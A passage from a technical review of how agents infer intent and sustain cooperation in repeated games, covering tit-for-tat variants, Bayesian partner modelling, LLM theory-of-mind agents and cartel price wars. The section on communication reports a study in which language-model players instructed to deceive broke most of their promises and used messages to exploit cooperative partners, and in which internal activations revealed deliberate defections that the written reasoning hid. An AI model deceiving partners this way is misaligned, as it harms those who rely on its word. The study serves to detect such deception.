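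In more complex games, the agent estimates the debit by simulating play from the current position many times, starting half of the simulations with the opponent's actual move and half with the cooperative one. An opponent that takes an unexpected route to its own coin in Coins therefore has a debit of about zero. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this method with a strategy that switched permanently to selfish play after any unexpected move. Two copies of that strategy earned 2 points each, compared with 63 for approximate Markov tit-for-tat and 68 for unconditional cooperators. A new agent trained against approximate Markov tit-for-tat learned to cooperate, whereas one trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

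### Two games of Pong

*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* compared the payoff-based and forward-looking strategies. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the players do best together by hitting the ball gently back and forth. In a risky version, the other player loses 2/p points with probability p, so the average loss is still 2. With p at 0.1, for example, a player who is scored on loses 20 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing.

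The comparison used the same three measures as the Fishery experiment. A negative safety score means defectors exploit the strategy, and a negative incentive means an opponent earns more against it by defecting than by cooperating.

| Game | Strategy | Payoff with a copy | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Standard | Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
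| Standard | Payoff-based | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard | Forward-looking | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky | Always cooperate | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky | Always defect | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Risky | Payoff-based | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky | Forward-looking | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

The two conditional strategies did about equally well in the standard game. In risky games of 1,000 turns, defectors exploited the payoff-based agent much more, and an opponent earned 5.7 points more by defecting against it than by cooperating. Against the forward-looking agent, an opponent still did better by cooperating.

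The payoff-based agent reacts too late because it has to wait for a loss. After the opponent has scored 10 times, there is a 0.9¹⁰ = 35% chance that the agent has not yet lost anything. The games are also too short for the evidence to accumulate. In the standard version, an unconditional cooperator loses about 24 points to a defector, so the defector scores about 12 times. If the defector scores 12 times in the risky version, there is a 28% chance that a cooperating agent loses nothing and its payoffs contain no sign of the attack. The forward-looking agent can respond as soon as the opponent plays a hostile shot.

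However, the forward-looking agent did worse with a copy of itself in both games, probably because errors in its estimates caused false alarms. Those estimates are harder to make in the risky game, where a loss that averages 2 points has a standard deviation of 6. The agent would have to average 144 simulated losses to reduce the standard error to half a point. If every opponent in the risky game were either a defector or a copy of the agent, looking ahead would give a higher average score only if more than about 27% were defectors.

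### The opponent's gain and the agent's loss

The debit measures what the opponent gains, not what the agent loses. Because the cooperative policy maximises the sum of both players' rewards, if a deviation is expected to bring the opponent 2 extra points, the agent's expected loss must be at least 2. But an opponent can also harm the agent without gaining anything. If it gives up 1 point to make the agent lose 3, its debit is −1, and under the published rule this spiteful act offsets a later selfish one.

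In the earlier game with actions U, D, L and R, the cooperative policies are U and R. If the agent plays U and the opponent plays L, the opponent loses 1 point and the agent loses 5. The debit is −1 whether the opponent was hostile or was trying to help but mistakenly expected the agent to play D, and the agent excuses the opponent either way. A rule based on the agent's own loss, like that of Morri and colleagues, would count 5 points against the opponent in both cases. Neither rule can distinguish hostility from a mistaken belief, because neither uses an estimate of what the opponent expected.

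Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, adapted the debit to count effects on the agent. Their Reciprocator agent keeps a running balance of how much the opponent's actions have changed its expected reward, minus how much its own actions have changed the opponent's. During training, it receives a bonus for helping the opponent when the balance is positive and for harming the opponent when the balance is negative. In Coins, two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect their own coins. Training with a Reciprocator also led an ordinary self-interested learner to collect more of its own coins.

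A Reciprocator compares the effect of each of the opponent's actions with the average effect of the opponent's usual behavior, so it doesn't need a cooperative policy in advance. Its drawback is that it gives no credit to an opponent that is always kind. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhou and colleagues found that the Reciprocator gradually began to exploit a learner that had become predictably cooperative, then returned to cooperation as the balance changed. They tested their agent against several other learning methods but not against approximate Markov tit-for-tat, so the 2017 comparison remains the more direct evidence about looking ahead.

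### Separating accidents from changes of policy

Looking ahead removes the effect of luck after an action, but not the effect of errors in the action itself. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat gives an accidental defection the same debit as a deliberate one, and the total debit does not decay over time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a threshold of 5 points, a third accidental defection would trigger punishment no matter how many cooperative rounds separated the three. If the opponent made errors 10% of the time, this would happen about every 30 rounds of cooperation.

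Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, had already proposed a way to recognise such errors in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They were inspired by a story from the First World War, in which a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise to the British for a salvo that he blamed on the Prussian artillery. The apology was convincing because the German infantry had kept the peace until then. Their program, DBS, likewise judges a surprising move by the opponent's record:

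1. DBS describes the opponent by four rules, one for each combination of moves in the previous round. It initially assumes that the opponent plays tit-for-tat.
2. When the opponent has responded to a situation in the same way several times in a row, DBS treats that response as a fixed rule.
3. If the opponent then breaks the rule, DBS counts a violation but continues to act as if the rule held. The count returns to zero when the opponent next follows the rule.
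4. If the count exceeds a limit, which was 4 in the most successful version, DBS concludes that the opponent has changed its policy and begins to learn new rules.

DBS chooses its moves by searching several rounds ahead for the best payoff against these rules. It must not react too quickly to errors, because they often come in clusters. Au and Nau calculated that, with a 10% error rate, there is an 84% chance of two errors in a row at some point in 200 rounds, and a 16% chance of three.

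Nine versions of DBS competed in a 2005 competition with 165 programs and a 10% error rate, and seven finished in the top ten. The best came third with an average score of 408.0, while tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2. The two programs ahead of it belonged to teams that had entered many other programs to give them points, and both teams' average scores were below 380. Against programs outside such teams, DBS and its opponent both cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat. A more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, achieved 55%, but it cooperated while its opponent defected in 20% of rounds, compared with 15% for DBS.

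The filter checks whether a move fits the opponent's policy, but it doesn't assess whether that policy is friendly. Au and Nau acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could play tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defect without provocation. DBS would treat these defections as errors.

### How the filter has fared since

DBS has had mixed results in later tournaments. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that it won 75% of 50,000 tournaments with a 5% error rate. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) found that, across 45,686 simulated tournaments of several types, it ranked highly only in those without errors, although Au and Nau had designed it for noisy play. In 2025, Knight and colleagues ran a 272-strategy tournament without errors, in which DBS came 15th, one place above the best of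 Axelrod's original entries. Its success evidently depends on the other entrants and the tournament settings.

Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested DBS and other strategies against a library of 239. DBS was the strongest existing strategy at error rates from 1% to 10%, but a simpler program beat it. The simpler program averages how often the opponent has cooperated in each of the four situations, giving more weight to recent rounds, and calculates the best long-run reply. This suggests that much of DBS's success came from adapting to its opponents rather than from its particular way of detecting errors.

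Hutter also proposed a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that deals with the hypocrite. Suppose the agent has cooperated N times and the error rate is ε. If the opponent always means to return cooperation, the agent should expect about εN defections, with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)N). Once the agent has cooperated at least five times, it forgives every defection as long as the total is less than two standard deviations above the expected number. With ε at 10%, it tolerates up to 15 defections in 100 rounds of cooperation, when 10 are expected, and up to 1,059 in 10,000 rounds, when 1,000 are expected. A hypocrite can therefore raise its defection rate by 5 percentage points over 100 rounds, but by only about 0.6 over 10,000.

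This strategy scored lower than the best tournament programs because it doesn't exploit opponents that never retaliate. But Hutter found that DBS, which does exploit them, fails to cooperate with a copy of itself. Each copy starts to defect after detecting that the other is forgiving, then detects the other's defection and keeps defecting. Hutter's final program switches from forgiveness to exploitation when it expects a higher payoff from exploitation. It switches back if it earns less than before or if the opponent earns more than it would from mutual cooperation. This program cooperated with its copy and still outscored all earlier strategies at every error rate tested.

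These tests rely on moves already labelled as cooperation or defection. An agent in a game like Coins could apply a similar test to debits, but it would first need to know how large a debit an ordinary error produces.

### What the agent has to know

An agent can't judge actions it doesn't see, so neither the debit nor the noise filter could work in Fishery. The agent must also be able to direct its response at the right player, which is why Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players.

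Value estimates have to be very accurate because small errors add up. If the agent overestimates the opponent's gain by just 0.01 points a turn, a perfect cooperator will have a debit of 10 points after 1,000 turns. Simulating the game avoids most of this bias but takes a lot of computation. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a neural network to estimate the debit directly. Training on cooperative play alone was not enough, because cooperators never take each other's coins and so the training data lacked the moves most important to evaluate. The network became accurate enough to maintain cooperation only after extra training on a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random play.

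Even a perfect estimate describes only the consequences that the agent expects. As with reading payoffs, the opponent may have expected something else. If the opponent doesn't know that taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, the agent will count each one against the opponent even though the opponent meant no harm.

The players must also agree on what counts as cooperation. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) points out that developers may reasonably train their agents on different standards of fairness, which can prevent the agents from coordinating. Suppose the opponent can choose between an outcome that gives the agent 7 points and the opponent 2, and one that gives each player 4. The first has the higher total, so approximate Markov tit-for-tat treats it as the cooperative choice. An opponent that values equality will choose the second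 and incur a debit of 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that designers could give their agent another standard by changing the reward used to train the cooperative policy. The agent would still punish an opponent that had learned a different standard.

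## Inferring motives when the opponent is also inferring yours

A player may refuse to help out of selfishness, by mistake, or because they fairly judge that the other player doesn't deserve help. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat gives all three refusals the same debit because their expected consequences are the same. Fair refusals cause the most trouble when both players cooperate conditionally. If one player withholds help because the other seemed selfish, and the other mistakes this for selfishness, each may keep punishing the other in response.

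An agent can recognise a fair refusal only if it knows how its own conduct has looked to the opponent. Damer and Gini's particle filter treats the opponent's belief about the agent as another unknown number. But the agent has seen much of the evidence behind that belief, including all its own actions, so it can work out what the opponent ought to believe.

### A weight that depends on belief

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, take this approach with an agent they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. (It is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator.) The agent chooses the action that maximises

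own payoff + sum over the other players of (other's payoff × probability that the other is also a Bayesian Reciprocator).

With two players, this is the attitude formula with A replaced by a probability. An agent has an attitude of 1 if it is sure it has met its own kind, and 0 if it is sure it hasn't. In Levine's model of human behaviour, the weight on another player's payoff also depends on beliefs about that player. A weight that can fall gives some protection against exploitation. The caring agents in Albarracin and colleagues' experiments lacked this protection because their weight was fixed.

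The agent updates the probability by Bayes' rule, starting from a list of types the opponent might be. The simplest version has three types: a Bayesian Reciprocator, an altruist whose attitude is always 1, and a selfish player whose attitude is always 0. The agent gives its own type a prior probability of 0.5, so that it begins by cooperating, and divides the rest equally between the other two. To calculate the likelihoods, it assumes that a player takes the action its type prefers with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the rate of action errors, and that the other actions share the remaining probability.

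An altruist or a selfish player prefers the same action whatever it believes. A reciprocator's preference depends on how likely it thinks the agent is to be a reciprocator too, so the agent has to know that belief to interpret the action.

### Two moves of Give or Keep

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues illustrate the inference with a version of the donation game in which two players, Alice and Bob, take turns choosing whether to give or keep. When one gives, the giver loses 1 point and the other player gains 3. For a reciprocator who believes with probability p that the other player is also a reciprocator, giving is worth 3p − 1, so it gives when p is above one third. On the first move p is 0.5, so it gives.

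Suppose action errors occur 10% of the time and Alice moves first. If she keeps, Bob multiplies the probabilities of the reciprocator and the altruist by 0.1 and that of the selfish type by 0.9. This gives 0.05, 0.025 and 0.225, which he rescales to 0.17, 0.08 and 0.75.

Now suppose that Bob moves first and keeps. By the same calculation, Alice thinks there is only a 0.17 chance that he is a reciprocator. If she is one herself, giving is worth 3 × 0.17 − 1 = −0.5 to her, so she prefers to keep. Bob can work this out, and he interprets her move accordingly:

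| What has happened | Alice is a reciprocator | Alice is an altruist | Alice is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice keeps on the first move | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Alice gives on the first move | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

When Alice keeps after Bob has kept, he becomes more confident that she is a reciprocator. Her keeping is strong evidence against altruism, but it doesn't distinguish a reciprocator from a selfish player, so the odds between those two types stay at 2 to 1. If Bob had ignored what she thought of him, he would have put the chance that she was a reciprocator at 0.17.

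The difference matters if Bob is a reciprocator who meant to give and slipped. With a probability of 0.64 that Alice is selfish, he still wants to help her, so he gives on the third move. This brings her belief about him back to 0.5, and if she is a reciprocator she gives on the fourth. Two tit-for-tat players in the same position would refuse each other until another slip. If Alice is selfish, Bob loses a point by giving on the third move. When she doesn't give on the fourth, the probability that she is selfish rises to 0.81, and he stops helping.

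The result in the last row of the table is less attractive. By giving to someone who refused her, Alice shows that she is probably an altruist, so Bob's attitude towards her is only 0.17. A Bayesian Reciprocator cares only about its own type and will exploit a known altruist.

### Avoiding an endless regress

Bob's inference about Alice depends on her belief about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. One way to stop the regress is to limit its depth. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a level-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment, while level-1 and level-2 agents assume their partner is one level below them.

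Two people approaching a narrow door show the difficulty. A level-0 person walks through. A level-1 person expects the other to walk through, and waits. A level-2 person expects the other to wait, and walks through. Two level-1 people both wait, while a level-0 and a level-2 person collide. Two people get through smoothly only if their levels differ by one, so the paper argues that an agent should estimate how deeply its partner reasons and adapt to it. Stanley and colleagues likewise suggest using the other agent's choices to estimate both its depth of reasoning and its preferences.

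Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues avoid levels. If Alice and Bob have seen the same moves, and each knows that the other has, an outsider who saw those moves would form a single set of beliefs about both players. Bob assumes that Alice believes about him what the outsider would, and Alice assumes the same of Bob's beliefs about her, so neither has to build a model within a model. In the example, Bob knows that his first move was a slip, but he does not expect Alice to know it because he knows an outsider would not.

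In a larger group, the agent keeps one set of beliefs for each subset of players who have observed the same events. If every interaction is private or every interaction is public, the number of subsets grows in proportion to the number of players. If different players see different events, it can reach 2 to the power of the number of players, or 1,024 for a group of ten.

### Tests in games that never repeat

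To test the agent, the researchers built a Game Generator that produces a new decision every time. One player chooses among several options, such as paying 1 to give another player 3, paying 2 to give a third player 7, or doing nothing. The number of options, the costs and the benefits are random, but a gift is always worth more than it costs. Tit-for-tat can't be used in these games because no action is labeled as cooperation or defection.

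The main experiments used populations of ten players, each a Bayesian Reciprocator, an altruist or a selfish player, with an error rate of 0.025. After the games, a randomly chosen player copied another player's type, with a higher chance of copying more successful types. Occasionally it switched to a random type instead. The researchers then calculated each type's long-run share of the population.

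When each pair played only one or two rounds, selfish players did best. From three rounds up, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type. In games of nine rounds, it outcompeted selfish players at any error rate below 0.3. Average payoffs were also high where it was common, so it was sustaining cooperation as well as displacing its rivals. When errors were more frequent, it needed longer games because each action contained less information.

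In another set of experiments, each pair met only once, but others could watch. The Bayesian Reciprocator needed no changes, since it can learn from actions towards a third player in the same way as from actions towards itself. It became the most common type when enough interactions were public, and it could sustain cooperation at action error rates above 0.2.

Observation errors did much more damage than action errors. When every interaction was public, selfish players took over when observers misperceived 7.5% of actions or more. An action error misleads everyone in the same way, so their beliefs still agree. After an observation error, they may not. If Bob gives but Alice sees him keep, she will expect him to understand her next refusal, but he will see no reason for it, because each is relying on an outsider's view that the other does not share.

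The researchers also tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in populations of 100 that included tit-for-tat, a more generous version, unconditional cooperators and defectors, and extortion strategies designed to gain more than their opponents. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, the cooperative strategies broke down once the error rate exceeded 0.1, and constant defection took over. The Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at two to three times that rate. It was the most common strategy in nearly all settings, whether players moved in turn or simultaneously.

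One reason for this tolerance is that the agent becomes more forgiving as it learns about its opponent. A single refusal on the first move is enough to stop a reciprocator from helping, but the same refusal after a long friendly record hardly changes its opinion of the opponent. Tit-for-tat reacts equally strongly to both.

Inference is easier in these tests than in Damer's random games. In the Game Generator, only one player acts at a time, so the payoffs are separable. The agent has to work out what the opponent thinks of it, but not which action or equilibrium the opponent expected.

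### Opponents outside the list

The Bayesian Reciprocator can recognise only the types on its list. In the simulations, the list contained exactly the types in the population, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it included the programs of tit-for-tat and the other rivals, which had no comparable information about the Bayesian Reciprocator. The results didn't depend much on the prior probability it gave to its own type, but they don't show what happens when the opponent's type is missing from the list.

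Suppose an opponent in the Give-Keep game alternates between giving and keeping, starting with a gift, and the agent uses the three-type list. The gift raises the probability that the opponent is a reciprocator from 0.5 to 0.64, and the refusal returns it to 0.5. The probability stays above one third, so the agent gives every time. Over two exchanges the opponent receives 6 points and loses 1, an average of 2.5 points per exchange, compared with 2 under full cooperation. The agent's average falls to 0.5. No type on the list would refuse half the time, but the update doesn't reveal this poor fit because Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with one another, and the effects of a gift and a refusal on their probabilities cancel out.

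*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) requires an agent's beliefs to give nonzero probability to anything that can happen. Allowing for action errors gives each individual move nonzero probability, but the alternating opponent shows that this is not enough to protect the agent.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the behaviour of a Bayesian Reciprocator without adopting it, because the agent judges others by their conduct, not by an outward marker. The claim holds for the selfish players in their simulations, who maximise only the current payoff. But a selfish player who looks ahead may keep giving until near the end, as in the centipede game, and the agent can only notice the change after losing something.

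People do think about how their choices will look. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* describes experiments in which people dividing the rewards of joint work cared about efficiency, equality and what others would infer about them. His model of these decisions adds observers' expected judgement to what the chooser values. An agent could in principle include such players in its list of possible opponents, but it would then have to estimate how much they cared about their image.

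Even the types on the list can be hard to distinguish. When a Bayesian Reciprocator played 20 rounds with an unknown partner, it usually recognised a selfish one within a few rounds but took much longer to tell an altruist from another reciprocator. In the Give-Keep game, two players who never refuse each other cannot learn which of these two types the other is, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 1. More varied games help because a reciprocator that is only 64% sure of its partner will not give up 2 points so that its partner gains 3, while an altruist will. Watching others play helps more, because an altruist keeps giving to players whom everyone knows to be selfish.

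### Inference without the opponent's view

Earlier models show what an agent loses if it ignores how its opponent sees it. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' 2016 model of play in the grid games described at the start of this report, each player can plan in two ways. In the cooperative mode, a player imagines a single planner who controls both players and maximises a weighted sum of their rewards, then carries out its own part of the plan. In the competitive mode, it maximises its own reward against an opponent it assumes will ignore it. After each round, it infers which mode the other player used and can then use the same mode itself.

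The weights in the joint plan determine who gives way. In one game, one player has to walk around the other and gets 7 points, while the other gets 9. The total is the same whichever player walks around, so two players who both want to cooperate could still block each other. In the model, each player can infer from the last round what weights the other seems to be using and move its own weights towards them. As a result, a player who keeps insisting on the better position tends to get it in later games.

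Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with about 50 pairs of people in each of four games, over 30 rounds. Its predictions of how often each pair would reach both goals correlated with the data at 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. For versions with only one mode of planning, the correlations were between 0.60 and 0.91 in two coordination games, and between −0.09 and 0.45 in two social dilemmas. The model used each pair's earlier rounds to predict the next, which makes high correlations easier to achieve. But the gap in the dilemmas is too large for that to explain, so people evidently do switch between cooperating and competing.

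This model infers only whether the other player is cooperating or competing. If a player competes in response to an apparent betrayal, the inference is the same as if that player had started the conflict.

A player using Bayesian tit-for-tat infers which strategy the opponent is most likely to be using and copies it. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* tests this strategy in games that last ten rounds on average, with a shared resource that any defection depletes. A gift gives the recipient ten times what the giver loses while the resource is rich, and twice what the giver loses once it is depleted. Bayesian tit-for-tat outcompeted eight to ten of 16 strategies that respond to the opponent's last move in a fixed way, depending on how easily the resource recovered. In populations without players who cooperated or played tit-for-tat in the rich state,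 it substantially raised cooperation under two of the three recovery rules.

However, Bayesian tit-for-tat does less well against a copy of itself. Each copy tries to learn a fixed strategy that the other does not have, so their beliefs never settle and they occasionally defect against each other. Unconditional cooperators earn more among themselves and can therefore invade a population of Bayesian tit-for-tat players. Constant defectors can then invade the cooperators.

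The agent Mahadew and Shock tested also learns how its opponent reacts without modelling what the opponent believes about it. This may be why its cooperation with a copy of itself collapsed at error rates that the Bayesian Reciprocator could tolerate. The comparison is only suggestive because the games and populations were different, but the difference in tolerance is what we would expect if recognising fair retaliation prevents a spiral of punishment.

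### Expressions and messages

Players who can communicate have another way to explain a refusal. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (Terada, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) models how people combine an opponent's choices with its facial expressions. Someone with an attitude near 1 should feel joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting a partner, while someone near 0 should feel the reverse. A defection followed by regret therefore counts less against the opponent than one followed by joy.

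They applied the model to data from 711 people who had each played a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a programmed counterpart. The counterpart followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy, and its expressions were cooperative, competitive or neutral. Before playing, participants received a good, bad or uninformative report of its reputation. The attitudes the model inferred correlated with participants' final ratings of the counterpart at 0.36, and its predictions of cooperation correlated with participants' own predictions at 0.42. These moderate correlations leave room for simpler explanations. The model also omits what the counterpart expected the participant to do, so it cannot identify a defection as a fair response.

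A player can use false expressions to seem more cooperative. When an extortionate counterpart smiled at the right moments, the model inferred a more cooperative attitude than the counterpart's choices alone would have suggested. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) found the same problem with written messages. The players were copies of a small language model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, instructed to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. Each game was 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a 10% error rate, and each pairing of types played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

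Messages helped honest players recover from slips. After a mutual defection, the probability that a neutral player returned to cooperation was 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. Benevolent players never broke a promise to cooperate and neutral ones did so about 1% of the time, but deceptive players broke 84% of theirs. The deceptive players' messages contained almost no information about what they would do next. In the two-player game, this eventually hurt them because their partners stopped cooperating.

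In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, cooperators could not withhold the benefits from one member of the group. A lone deceiver among three benevolent players earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each partner's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The ability to explain a refusal helps a liar most when the other players cannot respond to the liar alone.

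Tirapongprasert and colleagues also examined the player's internal network activity, which an ordinary opponent cannot see. A simple classifier using the activity just before the player acted perfectly separated a deceptive player's deliberate defections from its slips. The player's written reasoning gave no indication of which were which. Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds in this comparison were slips, so the result needs confirmation on other models and more data.

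### Language models that test hypotheses about a partner

Language models offer a possible answer to the problem of opponents outside the list, because they can propose new types during the game. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent around GPT-4 that works as follows:

1. The language model reads a record of the game so far and writes a hypothesis about the other player's strategy, such as "always defects".
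2. It uses the new hypothesis and up to five of the best earlier ones to predict what the player will do next.
3. Each hypothesis has a value V. After the player acts, a correct prediction counts as r = 1 and a wrong one as r = −1, and V changes by 0.3 × (r − V).
4. When a value reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis until the value falls below 0.7 again. If no hypothesis qualifies, it uses the newest.

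A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to reach 0.7. One wrong prediction disqualifies it again, since even a value of 1 falls to 0.4. This works well against an opponent that changes its strategy, but in a game with 10% action errors the agent would keep abandoning good hypotheses. The Bayesian Reciprocator's estimates, by contrast, become harder to overturn as evidence accumulates.

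Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of games for groups of agents. One game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where players move around a grid to collect resources for cooperating or defecting. In this game, the agent did better overall than the other agents based on language models and had the highest score in five of ten scenarios. It cooperated more steadily with tit-for-tat players than the others did, and forgave enough to avoid cycles of alternating defection. When partners began by defecting, it defected until they switched to conditional cooperation, then cooperated.

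OPRE, a reinforcement learning agent that doesn't state any hypotheses, had the best overall score in this game. Cross and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 often understood its opponent but wasted time walking to distant resources. They also point out that fixed rules such as tit-for-tat can do well in this game without identifying the opponent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores are a poor guide to what newer models could achieve with the same method.

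The hypotheses in this system mostly describe what a player does, not what it wants. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) takes this approach further. Its language model writes programs that might be producing the other player's behaviour, and Bayes' rule weights each one by how well it explains the observed actions. The list of programs is open-ended, so it could include one that alternates between giving and keeping. But a program that predicts every refusal doesn't show whether the player refuses out of selfishness or in response to a perceived wrong. An agent needs to know the motive to predict how the player will behave in a different game.

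*Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) comes closer to estimating motives. Its agent reads a description of the situation and the people in it, lists three to five intentions the partner might have, and updates their probabilities after each thing the partner says or does. The update is the same as the Bayesian Reciprocator's, but a language model estimates the likelihoods instead of calculating them from payoffs. This makes the method usable in conversation, where there is no payoff table, but makes its errors harder to trace.

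A correct inference also doesn't help an agent that fails to act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) attributes language models' poor play to broken links between what they observe, what they believe and what they do. It includes a test in which players give one-word clues and try to identify an impostor. The researchers use the probability the model assigns to each clue, supposing a given player is the impostor, to calculate the likelihood ratio that the model's beliefs should follow.

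Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, measured the link from belief to action in cooking games where both players receive the same reward. They counted how often an agent correctly identified what its partner was doing but carried on with a task that no longer fitted. Their own agent, which interrupts its task only when the partner's actions contradict a stable and confident estimate, made this error less often. Simpler rules could earn similar rewards, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game. The partner's goals are never in doubt in these games, so an agent in a social dilemma would face this problem and also have to infer its partner's motives.

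## Responding to effects without inferring intent

Most of the methods described so far are designed to infer what the opponent wants or believes, but an agent that cares only about its own payoff may not need to know this. Even a selfish opponent will help the agent if it gets a higher payoff from helping than from harming, and that help is worth as much to the agent as a kind opponent's. The agent then needs to respond to what the opponent does in a way that gives the opponent a higher payoff for cooperating.

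### Making cooperation pay

The simplest incentive is a threat to stop cooperating. In Nash reversion, a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every later round. Suppose two players use this strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma set out earlier, and δ is the weight each gives to a reward one round later. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is better if δ is above one half, even for a player with an attitude of 0. Neither player needs to know the other's attitude, because the threat deters anyone who wants points and is patient enough.

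Damer studies incentives in the Gift Exchange game. The agent decides which choice it will accept from the opponent. If the opponent makes that choice, the agent does the same. Otherwise, the agent makes a choice that punishes the opponent. Suppose that on each turn a player can either keep 1 point or give the other player 3. If the agent gives after a gift and keeps after a refusal, the opponent earns 3 points per exchange by giving and 1 by keeping. A selfish opponent that learns from experience will start to give.

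The same method can enforce unfair terms. If the agent returned only half of the opponent's gifts, the opponent would still earn 1.5 points per exchange by giving, while the agent would earn 3.5. Damer finds that in an endless game, an agent can get arbitrarily close to its maximum payoff against an opponent that learns its best reply. Harsh terms hurt an agent that values early rewards more than later ones, because the opponent takes longer to discover that giving brings it a small gain.

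Two agents do badly if both insist on their own terms or if both wait to learn the other's. Damer therefore proposes starting with greedy terms and relaxing them if the opponent does not learn to accept them. When he optimised such strategies by computer, agents generally compromised sooner if they expected the opponent to learn slowly or to hold out for longer.

### Price wars that nobody provoked

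These threats work because each player can see what the other did. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members cannot. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to produce less in order to keep prices high. In the model, each firm knows its own output and sees the market price, but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that another firm has secretly produced more than its share, or only that demand was weak. Nobody enforces the agreement from outside, so keeping it must be in each firm's own interest. The firms sustain it as follows:

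1. Every firm restricts its output as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger price.
2. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm returns for a fixed number of periods to the higher output it would choose without an agreement. This is a price war.
3. When the war ends, every firm restricts its output again.

Suppose two firms' average profits match the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earns 3 when both restrict output and 1 during a price war, and a firm that secretly expands earns 5. Weak demand pushes the price below the trigger in 10% of periods if both firms keep the agreement, and in 50% if one cheats. A war therefore starts after ten periods on average if both keep the agreement, and after two if one cheats.

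| Length of price war | Average profit from keeping the agreement | Average profit from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 periods | 2.54 | 2.60 |
| 4 periods | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| 10 periods | 2.00 | 1.67 |

A war of four periods is just long enough to make cheating unprofitable. A longer war also deters cheating but wastes more profit.

With a four-period war, each firm knows that the other has no reason to cheat. When the price falls, both can infer that demand was weak, but they start the war anyway to keep the threat credible, not because either suspects the other of cheating. If they let low prices pass, either firm could expand its output in every period and earn 5. Once the war has begun, a firm that restricted its output alone would earn 0 instead of 1, so its best reply is to fight.

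The firms still need informative evidence. In the example, a low price is five times as likely if one firm cheats as if neither does. If it were equally likely in both cases, no price war could deter cheating. The likelihood ratio that an agent would use to infer intent therefore matters here too, but it determines the strength of the incentive not to cheat instead of changing anyone's opinion.

### When each player sees something different

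The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they all know when a price war has started. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, explain why cooperation is harder to sustain when each player gets a private, imperfect signal of what the other did.

Suppose Alice and Bob both plan to use Nash reversion, and each sees the other's move correctly 95% of the time. After the first round, Alice gets a signal that Bob defected. If she is certain that he is following the strategy, she must conclude that the signal was wrong, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Bob has probably seen her cooperate, so defecting now would risk setting off a punishment for no reason. She therefore ignores the signal. But if Bob knows that she will ignore it, he can defect in the first round without being punished, so her certainty was unjustified.

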